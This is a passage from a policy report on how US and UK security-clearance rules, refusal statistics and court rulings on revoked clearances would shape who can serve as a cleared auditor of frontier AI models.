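Guideline L could affect more AI overseers than any other. It covers paid or voluntary work for any organisation, foreign or domestic, engaged in "analysis, discussion, or publication" on intelligence, defence, foreign affairs or "protected technology", a term the directive does not define. Many think tanks and universities fit this description, as would a nonprofit that publishes reports on AI and cyberattacks. Walsh and colleagues mention only foreign employers in their short list of examples, so an applicant who read nothing else might not realise that work for an American think tank can also be an issue.

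Such work is a concern only if it conflicts with the person's security duties and could increase the risk of a leak. A security office can examine the work and find no conflict. If it finds one, the applicant can resolve the matter by stopping the work. An engineer who volunteers at weekends could do that easily, but an auditor might have to quit their job. An official could therefore get rid of a critic without refusing a clearance, by finding a conflict and leaving the critic to choose between their job and their access.

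### Citizenship and limited access

Executive Order 12968 restricts clearances to US citizens, however trustworthy or skilled a foreigner may be. DCSA's *Security Assurances for Personnel & Facilities* describes the only substitute, a Limited Access Authorization, which lets a non-citizen see some classified material for one project and expires when that project ends. It covers material only up to the Secret level, although DCSA requires the same investigation as for Top Secret.

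Under the contractor rules, the person must have unusual expertise that a specific government contract urgently needs, and there must be no readily available American who has or could get a clearance. Officials must have decided that the information can go to the person's home country. The executive order also requires that officials be able to investigate the last ten years of the person's life. The authorisation is not an export licence.

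It also never covers intelligence information or legally restricted nuclear weapons data, which would rule out much of the classified work a foreign AI evaluator might want to do. For example, the NSA's benchmark for covered frontier models may count as intelligence information, and testing whether a model could help someone design a nuclear weapon may require the restricted data.

The contractor rules also disadvantage some American auditors. A firm may request clearances only for its own employees and consultants, and only for as many as its classified contracts require. The rules forbid it to build up a "cache of cleared employees". A new audit nonprofit could not clear its staff in advance, whereas a defence contractor could reassign cleared staff from other projects. The pool of auditors would then lean towards firms that already work for the government, even if every adjudicator were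 fair.

Short audits may have to rely on temporary eligibility, which officials can grant while they finish an investigation, but only if no adverse information calls the person's eligibility into question. Non-citizens cannot get it. If officials withdraw it, the person cannot appeal, because the rules do not treat the withdrawal as a denial.

### How Britain's rules differ

Britain is more open to foreigners. In *Vetting explained* (2025), the UK government's vetting service says relatively few posts are now reserved for UK nationals. Its staff still ask about nationality and overseas connections, especially to countries with which Britain has difficult relations.

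People who handle secrets need one of two main levels of clearance. According to the government's *National security vetting* (2024), a Security Check allows long-term access to Secret material and occasional supervised access to Top Secret. For this check, officials look at criminal records, credit history and the records of MI5, the domestic intelligence service. Developed Vetting, for frequent and uncontrolled access to Top Secret, adds a detailed interview, enquiries with referees and a full review of finances.

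How long an applicant has lived in Britain often matters more than their nationality. Officials need enough history to check, and the Cabinet Office's *HMG Personnel Security Controls* (2018) gives a range of three to ten years, depending on the level of clearance. A shorter stay does not necessarily rule an applicant out. *Understanding SC clearance criteria and what applicants need to know*, a guide from the job board Security Cleared Jobs and so a weaker source, gives five years as normal for a Security Check. According to the guide, Developed Vetting can look back ten years or more, and dual nationality is not an automatic bar but can complicate a case if the second country is hostile to Britain.

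Britain's policy is less reassuring for activists. The Cabinet Office includes "extreme beliefs" among the personal factors that officials may consider. It also says vetting should counter threats from people who wish to "overthrow or undermine parliamentary democracy by political, industrial or violent means". It defines neither phrase. A peaceful campaign for AI regulation plainly does not undermine democracy, but the inclusion of "political" means leaves more room to argue that it does than a rule limited to violence or lawbreaking would.

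In Britain, outsiders also have weaker rights of appeal than existing staff. Staff, including those of government contractors, can appeal within the department and then to an independent panel, which makes recommendations. Job applicants cannot appeal a vetting decision and may not learn why they were turned down. American applicants can ordinarily expect reasons and an appeal.

### Four invented applicants

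Suppose an American agency wants to sponsor four skilled evaluators for a classified test of an AI model. The outcomes below are predictions based on the wording of the rules, and real adjudicators might decide differently.

#### The protester

Police arrested an American engineer two years ago at a sit-in outside an AI company. She paid a small fine for trespass and has no other record. Guideline J, on criminal conduct, covers evidence of an offence even without a charge or conviction. An official could also call the sit-in disruptive under Guideline E. In her favour, the offence was minor and isolated, and she reported it on her form. She would probably get the clearance, perhaps with a warning. But the arrest might rule out temporary eligibility, and the test could end before the full investigation does.

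Her attitude to the protest could change the result, because several of the mitigating conditions depend on the conduct being unlikely to recur. A person who broke the law on principle may think she should do it again, which would make it harder for her to sincerely promise not to than for someone who got into a drunken fight at 20. If she tells the investigator that she would join another sit-in, the official could cite the criteria to refuse her clearance. Several arrests would also hurt her case, because a pattern of minor offences is a listed concern.

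Guideline A fits poorly with a protest against a private company. It would be more relevant if her group had blockaded a federal AI laboratory, because preventing officials from doing their jobs is one of the aims the guideline lists.

#### The published critic

As the guidelines are written, an American policy analyst who has spent five years attacking the government's AI policy in newspapers should get a clearance if he has no arrests or foreign ties. No guideline covers his articles as such.

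But he works at a think tank that publishes on defence technology, so a security officer would have to consider Guideline L. The officer might find no conflict, or might require him to give up the job. Once he had access, prepublication review could also delay publication of his writing if the agency's agreement required it.

His position would be worse if one of his articles had quoted a leaked government document. Investigators might ask who gave it to him. Under Guideline E, refusing to answer a security official's question normally leads to denial of a clearance, so he could be denied one for protecting his source, even though auditors also need to keep confidences.

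#### The professor with Chinese co-authors

An American professor of computer science has written eight papers with colleagues at a Chinese university, which also gave him a research grant that ended six years ago. Guideline B (foreign influence) is the main obstacle to his getting a clearance. Guideline C (foreign preference) could also apply if the grant came with a position at a state institution, and Guideline E (personal conduct) could apply if he deliberately left the grant off a form for his employer or an American funder.

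His best arguments are that he disclosed everything, that the grant ended long ago and that his family and career are in the United States. He has a fair chance, perhaps with extra monitoring, if he has stopped working with the Chinese group, but refusal is more likely if he still talks to them every week. Although he can account for his own conduct, he cannot prove that nobody will ever put pressure on his co-authors, and any doubt counts against him. Ending the collaboration would help his application, but he would lose some of his knowledge of Chinese AI research, which might be one reason the agency wanted him.

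#### The French evaluator

A French citizen who has tested language models for ten years, most recently at an American nonprofit, cannot get a US clearance because of her citizenship, however well she would do under Guidelines A to M. Her employer could request limited access for her if it had a suitable government contract, but it would have to show that no qualified American was readily available. The agency would also have to confirm that the material could be released to France. Ordinarily, she would be left out of a classified test.

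She would have even less chance if she worked for the French government. According to a Defense Department checklist reproduced by ATO Pathways, only non-citizens who do not represent a foreign government or other entity can get limited access. This would exclude many of the people an allied country might send to check an American model.

Dual citizenship alone would not disqualify a French expert from a US clearance if she became an American citizen and kept her French passport. In Britain, she could expect to be considered for a Security Check after about five years' residence, without becoming a British citizen.

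### Political opinion and the few outright bars

American citizens face few absolute bars to a clearance. An agency cannot clear a current unlawful drug user or an addict. It needs a waiver to give the most restricted categories of information to someone who was sentenced to more than a year in prison and served at least a year. Almost everything else, including arrests, foreign ties and past leaks, is a matter of judgement.

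Directive 4 forbids officials to discriminate by race, colour, religion, sex, national origin, disability or sexual orientation, but not by political opinion. An official who disliked a critic's views would still need another reason to deny clearance, and might be tempted to cite "questionable judgment" in Guideline E because the term is so broad. The US Constitution protects political speech, but that does not settle how much the courts help people who lose clearances. According to Britain's vetting policy, tribunals in Northern Ireland can hear complaints of discrimination based on political opinion.

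### Why practice may differ from the text

Officials can apply the clearance guidelines more strictly without changing them. Federal News Network (2026) reported in January that the Air Force had changed how it reviews cases involving its special access programmes, which protect especially sensitive information. Meyer, a lawyer quoted in the report, said that the system had been permissive since the early 1990s and was now returning to older practices. He advised people to carry less debt and be more "tight-lipped". Auditors would find it awkward to be tight-lipped, because their job is to report what they find.

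Officials may also skip the procedures. Hannah writes that he lost his clearance in 2025 without an interview, a specific allegation or an explanation. His account does not establish whether anyone invoked the national security exception to the requirement for written reasons. The wording of the rules also cannot show how often officials refuse people like the four applicants, or how many potential overseers read the guidelines and decide not to apply.

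## What clearance records and statistics show about who is screened out

Officials refuse few applicants for American security clearances, and the usual reason is financial problems. But refusal figures leave out everyone who lacks citizenship, finds no sponsor or decides not to apply. Among AI experts, these people probably far outnumber those who are refused. The figures are also old, some are wrong, and none concerns AI auditors.

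### How many people hold a clearance

Defense Department records listed about 5.5 million people as eligible for a clearance early in fiscal year 2026, which began in October 2025, according to ClearanceJobs. Only 2.2 to 2.4 million of them had access to classified information. The rest were eligible but had no current job that required that access. The *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* (2026), from the Performance Accountability Council, which runs vetting reform, explains that the department's count includes people who have left but are still eligible. The count excludes four intelligence agencies, including the NSA.

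Earlier counts covered the whole government. ODNI's *Fiscal Year 2019 Annual Report on Security Clearance Determinations* (2020) counted 4.2 million people eligible for access to classified information in October 2019, 2.9 million of whom had access. GAO put the total at 5.4 million in October 2022, but its figure also includes people in sensitive positions. The three counts measure different groups, so comparing them doesn't show exactly how fast the total has grown.

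A group this large, roughly one American adult in 50, must contain people of every political opinion. But the counts aren't broken down by skill, so they don't show how many members could evaluate an AI model. ClearanceJobs notes that military service is generally the largest source of people who enter the job market with a clearance. An audit firm that needs staff quickly might hire from the three million people who are eligible but not using their clearance, and end up with a staff of veterans even though nobody rejected a critic of the government.

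### How often officials refuse

In the 2021 fiscal year, the Defense Department's adjudication office closed 836,461 cases and denied or revoked 1,810 clearances, about 0.2 percent of the cases. These figures come from Jones's *Security Clearance Denial Rates*, a job site's guide for cleared workers, which traces each number to an official document. The caseload also includes checks for building passes, suitability reviews and alerts about people who already had clearances, so 0.2 percent is not an applicant's chance of refusal.

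It was also an unusual year. After a lawyer's freedom of information request, ClearanceJobs (2021) reported that the department had denied or revoked about 5,657 clearances a year from 2016 to 2019, and 3,793 in 2020, when the pandemic slowed the work. Even 5,657 would be only 0.7 percent of the 2021 caseload. The same request showed 1,421 denials and revocations by late April 2021, a pace of about 2,500 for the year. Either decisions slowed sharply after April or the two counts include different things.

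Some intelligence agencies refuse people much more often. ODNI last published rates for named agencies for the 2015 fiscal year, and Jones reproduces them:

| Agency | Denied | Revoked |
|---|---|---|
| CIA | 8.5% | 0.5% |
| National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency | 7.0% | 0.6% |
| NSA | 6.1% | 2.3% |
| National Reconnaissance Office | 4.7% | 1.0% |
| FBI | 0.1% | 2.0% |
| State Department | 0.1% | 0.1% |
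| Defense Intelligence Agency | 0.0% | 0.5% |

The NSA's rate is the most relevant to AI oversight, because the NSA decides which AI models count as covered frontier models, but the rate is not stable. The Federation of American Scientists' *Security-Cleared Population Declined by 12% Last Year* (2015) reports that a year earlier the NSA had denied 9.2 percent and the CIA 6.5 percent. It also repeats ODNI's warning that agencies report their denials differently. The FBI and the State Department, for example, may drop an applicant during a suitability review and not record a clearance denial, so their low rates do not prove that they screen out a smaller share of applicants than the CIA.

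The public cannot update the table. ODNI stopped naming the agencies in its report for 2016, as the Project On Government Oversight's *Government Security Clearances Continue to Drop, Backlogs Remain* noted. Officials had disagreed about how much to publish, and those who wanted to publish less won, according to the Federation of American Scientists. In the report for 2019, ODNI blacked out all the denial and revocation rates. Federal law, as published by FindLaw, still requires a yearly count of unfavourable decisions, but the count goes to committees of Congress, which have no duty to publish it. Jones found no public edition after April 2020.

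### What the GAO audit does to these rates

In December 2025, GAO reported on 305 clearance statistics that ODNI used to oversee seven agencies during one quarter of 2024. It found that 118 were inaccurate and another 73 were incomplete, for a total of 63 percent. More than half of the inaccurate ones were off by at least 50 percent.

The errors affect the totals needed to calculate a refusal rate. Of 112 statistics on completed clearance decisions, 23 were inaccurate and 24 incomplete. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite images, reported 839 Top Secret decisions about contractors' staff in one quarter, but its own case files showed 142. Agency officials told GAO that they had included decisions about people already under continuous monitoring. If the agency had, hypothetically, refused ten contractors' employees that quarter, the refusal rate would be about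 1 percent using the reported total and about 7 percent using the case files.

Counts of clearance holders were even less reliable. GAO checked whether figures that agencies had entered in two places matched, and only 4 of the 28 passed.

The audit covered a single quarter, so it doesn't prove that the rates for 2015 or 2021 are wrong. GAO chose the seven agencies for variety, and its results don't extend to other agencies, although these seven report on more than 90 percent of clearance holders. GAO could check whether an agency's totals matched its files, but not whether the files were accurate.

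Every rate quoted here is therefore a rough estimate. We can reasonably conclude that refusals are rare in most of the Defense Department and much more common at several intelligence agencies. But a difference of two or three percentage points between agencies or years could simply reflect how records were kept.

### Why people are refused

The Defense Office of Hearings and Appeals publishes its individual decisions on contractors' staff, so outsiders can count the reasons for them without relying on ODNI's data. Auditors from private firms would probably be contractors too, so these cases are the closest available comparison.

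The table's yearly appeal counts come from ClearanceJobs' *Top Reasons for Security Clearance Denial in 2018* (2018) and a ClearanceJobs article on 2020 and 2021. The table also includes a count of actual denials, which Jones took from a Defense Department letter to Congress covering 486 contractor denials issued up to mid-October 2017. A case can involve several guidelines.

| Guideline | Denials, 2017 | Appeals, 2018 | Appeals, 2020 | Appeals, 2021 |
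|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial considerations | 378 | 1,224 | 287 | 318 |
| Personal conduct | 102 | 501 | 123 | 94 |
| Drug involvement | 66 | 168 | 42 | 71 |
| Criminal conduct | 63 | 144 | 24 | 43 |
| Foreign influence | 33 | 234 | 56 | 49 |
| Foreign preference | 23 | 46 | 6 | 6 |
| Allegiance | Not listed | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In 2025 the appeals office published 627 cases, and financial problems still outnumbered all other issues combined, according to Hakamaa, a former background investigator who writes for ClearanceJobs.

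Few cases involve allegiance, the guideline that sounds most like a test of political loyalty. ClearanceJobs' *Top Causes of Clearance Denial and Revocation in 2023* (2024) found two among 950 cases, after several years without any. ClearanceJobsBlog describes one allegiance case in which a contractor who had taken an interest in the QAnon conspiracy theory and a militia movement got his clearance. That outcome gives some reason to think a campaigner for AI regulation with no arrests could get one too.

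Guideline L, which covers outside activities such as think-tank work, does not appear in the list of reasons for the 486 denials or in a companion list for 114 suspensions. This suggests that officials seldom refuse anyone on that ground. But the records would not show a denial if a security officer told an applicant to leave a think tank and the applicant either left or withdrew the application.

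The records have no category for protest or criticism. An arrest at a sit-in would appear under criminal conduct, along with assault and drunk driving, and a decision against an activist for "disruptive" behaviour could be among the 501 personal conduct cases in 2018. Someone would have to read the individual decisions to find out how many involved protest or criticism.

Appeals are also a skewed sample. Foreign influence was the third most common issue in appeals, but it was not among the top five reasons DCSA gave for all denials and revocations in 2022, according to ClearanceJobs' *How Long Does It Take to Get a Security Clearance* (2022). People with foreign relatives may be more willing to appeal than people with unpaid debts. By ClearanceJobs' count, the person got a clearance in 230 of the 950 appeals in 2023.

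### Foreign ties and ethnicity

Denial rates for applicants with foreign ties vary by country. BloombergQuint's *Mistrust and the Hunt for Spies Among Chinese Americans* reports that since 2010 the rate has risen by 17 percentage points for people with ties to China, while falling from 64 to 48 percent for those with ties to Iran and from 52 to 45 percent for those with ties to Russia. Rates this high almost certainly describe contested cases, since the Defense Department refuses very few applicants overall. They don't imply that an AI researcher with a brother in Shanghai has an even chance of being turned down, though she would probably have a harder time getting a clearance than she would have had 20 years ago.

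Some of the people affected never appear in the statistics. Some lawyers told the same reporters that they no longer take Chinese American clients because they fear wasting the clients' money. One lawyer had clients who would not phone their mothers in China, because they would have to report a foreign contact.

Applicants with ties to a friendly country can also be refused clearance. Between 1996 and early 2006, officials decided 47 published appeals involving Israel and refused 29 of the applicants, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Foreign Influence, Israel and the Security Clearance Process*. Those cases are old, and the government has since rewritten its guidelines.

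It is unknown whether officials treat ethnic groups differently. RAND studied racial bias in the clearance process and could not determine whether disparities exist, but it identified ways they could arise. Debt, drug cases and criminal records are more common in some groups for reasons that have little to do with trustworthiness, and investigators may be more comfortable with people like themselves.

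Strict treatment of foreign ties can also deprive an agency of expertise it wants, on Chinese AI research and other subjects. The Federation of American Scientists' *Foreign Influence and Security Clearance Determinations* says that the best linguists and regional experts almost always have relationships in the region they study.

### Waiting for a decision

A clearance can arrive too late to be useful. In 2026, industry applicants waited an average of 243 days for a first Top Secret clearance and 197 days for Secret, ClearanceJobs reported, citing figures DCSA gave an advisory committee. For Top Secret, the investigation took 97 days and the decision another 126.

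These delays would be too long for the 30 days of early access under Executive Order 14409, or for the reports that the FRONTIER Act would require every six months. If an agency started clearing an auditor in early December 2026, an average Top Secret case would end in August 2027. By then, developers would probably have replaced the models the auditor was supposed to examine.

Older official processing times look shorter partly because, until recently, officials reported only the fastest 90 percent of cases. The Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026) shows that the investigation stage for high-risk posts took 67 days for the fastest 90 percent and 82 days for all cases. GAO also found that a DCSA calculation error understated the times further from 2020 to 2024.

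About 80 percent of people can start work before the final decision, according to the Performance Accountability Council, though only about half of agencies supplied data and the figure includes posts that need no clearance. Applicants whose first checks turn something up, such as a recent arrest or a Chinese grant, are more likely to have to wait through the full investigation.

### How many AI experts would be left

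Roughly 70 percent of leading AI researchers in the United States were foreign-born or foreign-educated in July 2023, according to an estimate by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology cited in Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*. More recently, 38 percent of researchers who published at leading AI conferences, including NeurIPS 2024, had earned their first degree in China, up from 29 percent five years earlier.

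Neither figure measures the number of non-citizens. The 70 percent includes immigrants who have become Americans, and could include Americans who studied abroad. Many leading researchers have also never done an audit. Companies do not publish the citizenship of their staff, so the share of qualified evaluators the citizenship rule would exclude is unknown. The 70 percent figure is still relevant to immigrants who have naturalised, because they can apply for a clearance but are more likely than other Americans to have parents or old classmates abroad.

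#### A hypothetical pool of 1,000 evaluators

This example uses invented numbers to compare the three ways people drop out. Of 1,000 people qualified to evaluate frontier models, 500 are not US citizens and drop out immediately. Of the 500 citizens, 150 (30 percent) either find no sponsor or choose not to apply. Officials refuse 5 percent of the 350 who apply, or about 17 people, which leaves about 333.

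The 5 percent refusal rate is between the Defense Department's fraction of 1 percent and the CIA's 8.5 percent. The 30 percent is a guess, but the Performance Accountability Council acknowledges that many otherwise qualified candidates have given up on government work to avoid vetting, though it doesn't estimate how many. Sponsorship is also harder for small organisations, which AI audit groups often are. Start-ups and smaller universities cannot afford to sponsor vetting for all their employees, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Protecting America's S&T Ecosystem*.

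The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Not citizens | Do not apply | Refused | Remain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 500 | 150 | 17 | 333 |
| Officials refuse 0.2% of applicants | 500 | 150 | 1 | 349 |
| Officials refuse 8.5% | 500 | 150 | 30 | 320 |
| 10% of citizens do not apply | 500 | 50 | 22 | 428 |
| 60% of citizens do not apply | 500 | 300 | 10 | 190 |
| 30% of the pool are non-citizens | 300 | 210 | 24 | 466 |
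| 70% of the pool are non-citizens | 700 | 90 | 10 | 200 |

Refusals exclude the fewest people in every row. In the starting case, officials would have to turn down 43 percent of applicants for refusals to equal the number of citizens who never applied. More lenient adjudication would therefore add very few evaluators, while limited access for foreign experts or help with sponsorship could add many more.

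#### Fair decisions can still produce a skewed pool

Suppose 100 of the 500 citizens in the starting case are outspoken critics of the government. Sixty of them never apply, because they expect a refusal or don't want prepublication review. Of the other 400 citizens, 90 don't apply. Officials then refuse 5 percent of each group.

As before, about 333 people are cleared, but only 38 of them are critics. Critics' share falls from 20 percent of the qualified citizens to about 11 percent of the cleared ones, even though every official behaved fairly. The refusal statistics would show two rejected critics and about 15 other people, so nobody would suspect anything from them.

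No survey has established whether AI critics avoid applying at such a rate. Asking evaluators whether they would apply and, if not, why would reveal more about this selection effect than perfect denial figures.

### Do the criteria pick out people who would betray secrets?

Losing so many experts might be acceptable if the criteria reliably identified dangerous people. The evidence for the foreign-ties criteria comes mainly from studies of caught spies. According to ClearanceJobs's summary of a March 2008 government study, 35 percent of Americans who had spied against their country since 1990 were naturalised citizens, and 58 percent had relatives or close friends overseas.

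An adjudicator needs to know how many people with foreign ties become spies, which those shares of spies don't show. Suppose that 5 in 10,000 applicants would betray secrets, and that 1,000 of the 10,000 are naturalised citizens. If naturalised citizens account for 35 percent of the betrayals, they would be nearly five times as likely as other applicants to betray secrets, but fewer than two of the 1,000 would do so.

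Studies of spies have other weaknesses as evidence for screening. They cover only spies who got caught, and investigators may look harder at people with foreign connections. Any spy in these studies who held a clearance had passed the screening.

The reasoning behind the foreign-influence guideline is also open to question. In a case published by the Defense Office of Hearings and Appeals, an applicant with ties to China agreed that the country was hostile but disputed that it would threaten his relatives to get secrets from him. He had researched reported espionage cases and found such coercion extremely rare. He stood to benefit from that conclusion, and a foreign government can exploit family ties without threats, for instance by appealing to affection or offering a relative a job.

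#### The false-alarm problem

When betrayal is rare, even a good screen turns away mostly innocent people. Of the same 10,000 applicants, five would betray secrets. If a screen catches 60 percent of the betrayers and wrongly rejects 4 percent of everyone else, it stops three betrayers, misses two, and turns away about 400 people who would have done no harm.

Nobody knows the real catch rate, because officials cannot observe what a rejected applicant would have done. But the actual refusal rate limits how many harmless people they can turn away. If officials refused only 0.2 percent of applicants, they would turn away about 20 people in 10,000. At least 15 of those 20 would be harmless, even if officials caught all five betrayers.

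A government could reasonably accept 400 wrongful refusals to stop three spies, because one thief with a copy of a frontier model's weights could do permanent damage, and most rejected applicants can find other work. The trade-off is worse for AI auditing because there are so few experts. In the pool example, the same screen would wrongly reject 14 evaluators out of 350 applicants, and it would have to process about ten such groups, on average, to prevent one betrayal.

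This calculation covers only the initial clearance decision. The prospect of an investigation may deter some people who intend to steal, and continuous vetting can pick up later warning signs. No initial screen could catch someone who is loyal when cleared but starts selling secrets years later. Logging what auditors do and preventing them from copying model weights would also protect against that person, whatever their nationality or politics.

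## Cases of clearances withdrawn from critics, and what the courts allow

A government that refuses hardly anyone a clearance can still revoke the clearances of the few people it most wants to punish. A handful of cases can show what officials can do to a critic and how courts will respond, but not how often this happens. None of the people in these cases was an AI auditor, although some had jobs much like an AI auditor's.

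### Oppenheimer and Greene

In December 1953, the Atomic Energy Commission suspended the clearance of J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had run the laboratory that built the first atomic bomb and who was still advising the US government. Most of the charges concerned his Communist friends, relatives and donations in the 1930s and 1940s. Another concerned his opposition to the hydrogen bomb, a subject on which the government had asked for his advice.

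A three-member board heard Oppenheimer's case in private in April and May 1954. His lead lawyer had no clearance and had to leave the room when classified evidence came up. The FBI had also been listening to Oppenheimer's conversations with his lawyers. The board found him loyal but voted two to one against restoring his clearance. The Atomic Energy Commission agreed by four to one, a day before his consulting contract was due to expire. The majority cited his character and associations, including lies he had told security officers during the war, and did not rely on his hydrogen bomb advice. Historians still argue about how much that advice, and a feud with the commission's chairman, contributed to the case.

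In December 2022, 55 years after J. Robert Oppenheimer's death, Energy Secretary Jennifer Granholm vacated the decision to revoke his clearance because the Atomic Energy Commission had broken its own rules. An AI evaluator who advised against a military project would be in a similar position to Oppenheimer's and could face charges unrelated to that advice.

William Greene's case is less famous but closer to a private auditor's. He was the general manager of a company that did work for the Navy. In 1953 officials withdrew his clearance over alleged Communist associations, relying partly on informants he could not question. The company didn't need a manager who couldn't see its classified work, so he lost his $18,000 salary and ended up working as a draughtsman for $4,400.

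In *Greene v. McElroy* (1959), the Supreme Court ruled for Greene on the narrow ground that neither Congress nor the president had authorised officials to take away someone's livelihood on evidence the person could not challenge. The court did not decide whether the Constitution would allow such authorisation. President Eisenhower responded in 1960 with an executive order that gave contractors' staff written reasons and, in most cases, a hearing. An auditor working under a classified contract would still depend on rules of this kind.

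### Why courts rarely review the decision itself

The Supreme Court was much more deferential in *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988). The Navy had refused Thomas Egan a clearance because of his criminal record, so he lost his job at a naval facility. He appealed to the Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears federal employees' complaints about dismissal. The court held that the board could review whether the job required a clearance and whether the Navy had followed its procedures, but not whether the Navy was right to refuse the clearance.

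The ruling contains the government's best reply to critics of the clearance system. Nobody has a right to a clearance, and the Constitution makes the president responsible for protecting military secrets. An adjudicator has to predict what a person might do under pressure years from now, and a judge has no obvious way to set the acceptable risk of betrayal at 2 percent rather than 4.

Egan's case concerned an administrative board, but federal judges have since applied its reasoning to courts. In *Lee v. Garland* (2024), the federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit) held that courts cannot hear even a constitutional challenge to the merits of a clearance decision. It refused to hear a claim that officials had violated the First Amendment, which protects free speech, among other claims. Courts elsewhere also follow *Egan*. In April 2026, a former Homeland Security employee lost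 an appeal in Chicago over a clearance that he believed had stalled because he had complained of disability discrimination, according to Bloomberg Law's *Former DHS Worker's Appeal of Security Clearance Review Denied* (2026).

People can still sue over the methods officials used to withdraw a clearance. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025), which Judge Amir Ali wrote in the case of lawyer Mark Zaid, sets out which claims the D.C. Circuit has allowed.

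| Complaint | Can a court in Washington hear it? | Case |
|---|---|---|
| Officials misjudged the risk | No | *Egan*, *Lee* |
| Officials assessed the person individually but retaliated for speech | No, if the claim attacks the basis of the decision | *Lee* |
| Investigators asked questions that violated constitutional rights | Yes | *Greenberg* (1993) |
| A colleague outside the security office knowingly made a false report, in breach of discrimination law | Yes | *Rattigan* (2012) |
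| Officials revoked the clearance without assessing the person at all | Yes, according to five district court rulings, all under appeal | *Zaid* and four law firm cases |

The second row matters most to an outspoken auditor. Suppose an agency dislikes her newspaper articles, opens an ordinary review and finds "questionable judgment" under Guideline E. She gets written reasons and loses her appeal within the agency. If she then argues in court that the articles were the real reason, the judge probably could not consider that claim under *Lee*.

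Challenging a general policy might be easier. In a 2017 opinion that Ali quotes, an appeals judge wrote that he would hear a claim if the plaintiff could show that the government treated Muslims or naturalised citizens differently as a matter of policy or practice. That was one judge's view, and an immigrant AI researcher who suspected such a policy would need refusal figures that the government does not publish to prove it.

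### Mark Zaid

Zaid has represented government employees and whistleblowers for three decades and had held a clearance for more than two. In 2019 he advised the intelligence officer whose complaint about President Trump's dealings with Ukraine led to an impeachment. Trump called him a "sleazeball" and suggested he should be sued, "maybe for treason".

In February 2025 Zaid sued the government on behalf of FBI employees who had investigated the attack on the Capitol. Four days later, a news outlet reported that Trump planned to revoke Zaid's clearance. The Director of National Intelligence announced the revocation on social media in March. On 22 March Trump wrote in a memorandum that access to classified information for Zaid and 14 other people was "no longer in the national interest". According to ACLU of D.C.'s *Zaid v. Executive Office of the President* (2026), the others included Joe Biden,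 Kamala Harris and New York's attorney general, Letitia James.

The government acknowledged that no agency had assessed Zaid individually. Its lawyers argued that courts had no power to intervene and that officials might have acted to protect classified information. Ali did not find the second argument credible because Trump had not mentioned national security in the memorandum. On 23 December 2025, Ali ordered the government not to enforce the memorandum against Zaid while the case continued.

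Ali held that Zaid was likely to succeed in showing that officials had retaliated against him for speech the First Amendment protects, interfered with his clients' right to choose their lawyer, and denied him due process. Due process means fair procedures before the government takes away a person's liberty or property.

The due process ground would help an AI auditor less than it appears to. Losing a clearance does not by itself violate a person's liberty, so Zaid had to show that the revocation had shut him out of his chosen career and that officials had damaged his reputation. He could show both because officials had attacked him in speeches, interviews and a press release. An auditor would find it harder to sue on this ground if the agency withdrew her clearance without publicly accusing her of anything. If she could still examine AI models for private clients, she would also find it harder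 to prove that the government had ended her career.

The order protects only Zaid, although the memorandum also targeted 14 others, according to AP's *Judge blocks Trump effort to strip security clearance from attorney* (2025). Law360's *Zaid v. Executive Office of the President et al* reports that in January 2026 government lawyers told the judge they would reinstate Zaid's clearance but left open the possibility that agencies would revoke it again for new reasons. If an agency did so after an individual review, he might have to prove that the review was a sham, and *Lee* would make that difficult.

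### The law firms and the appeals

In 2025 Trump also issued orders to suspend the clearances of lawyers at several large law firms, restrict their access to federal buildings and officials, and make government contractors disclose whether they had hired the firms. Some firms made deals with the administration. Perkins Coie, Jenner & Block, WilmerHale and Susman Godfrey sued and won in the district court, according to States United's *Perkins Coie LLP v. U.S. Department of Justice*.

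The judges in those cases distinguished between national security and the vaguer "national interest". The Perkins Coie judge reasoned that reviewing a general policy on clearances could hardly intrude on national security if the government didn't cite security as the reason for the policy. A future administration could avoid this problem by citing national security and writing a short assessment of each person.

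The government appealed. According to the Washington Examiner's *Court allows DOJ to proceed with appeal over law firm executive orders*, its lawyers told the D.C. Circuit on 2 March 2026 that they planned to drop the law firm appeals, but they soon changed their minds and the court let them continue. Three judges heard the law firms' cases and Zaid's on 14 May. The Texas Lawbook reported that the arguments lasted more than two hours, though the court had set aside 20 minutes for each side.

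The government's lawyer, Abhishek Kambli, told the judges that no court could review a president's decision to revoke a clearance, even if the president revoked it because of someone's race or religion, or because the person refused to pay a $1 million bribe (Foretek, 2026, *DOJ Asserts Broad Power In BigLaw Executive Order Appeal*). The judges pressed him on the difference between national security and national interest. Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Makes Little Headway in Push to Revive Trump Law Firm Orders* (2026) reported that the law professor Stephen Gillers thought the firms' lawyer was more persuasive.

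The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Zaid v. Executive Office of the President* still listed Zaid's case as ongoing in July, and there has been no sign since then of a ruling in any of the five appeals. If the government wins, a president can remove people from classified work by putting their names on a list. If it loses, agencies will have to assess each person first, but judges in Washington still won't review the merits of those assessments.

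In September 2026, a divided D.C. Circuit panel held that the Pentagon was justified in citing national security to exclude Anthropic's Claude models from its supply chain, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Denies Anthropic's Security Risk Suit Against DOD*. The case did not involve anyone's clearance, but an audit firm that lost government work on security grounds could expect the Pentagon to cite the ruling.

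### Christopher Krebs and his employer

Christopher Krebs led the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which protects civilian networks and helps states secure elections, until Trump dismissed him in November 2020. Krebs had refused to support Trump's false claim that the election was stolen. By 2025 he was an executive at SentinelOne, a cybersecurity company.

On 9 April 2025, in the White House's *Addressing Risks from Chris Krebs and Government Censorship*, Trump accused Krebs of censoring conservatives and "baselessly" denying that the 2020 election was rigged. He told agencies to revoke any clearance Krebs held and ordered an investigation of Krebs's time in government. He also told officials to suspend the clearances of people at "entities associated with Krebs, including SentinelOne", pending a review, but set no deadline for it. Reuters' *Cybersecurity industry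 falls silent as Trump turns ire on SentinelOne* (2025) noted that he offered no evidence that SentinelOne had done anything wrong.

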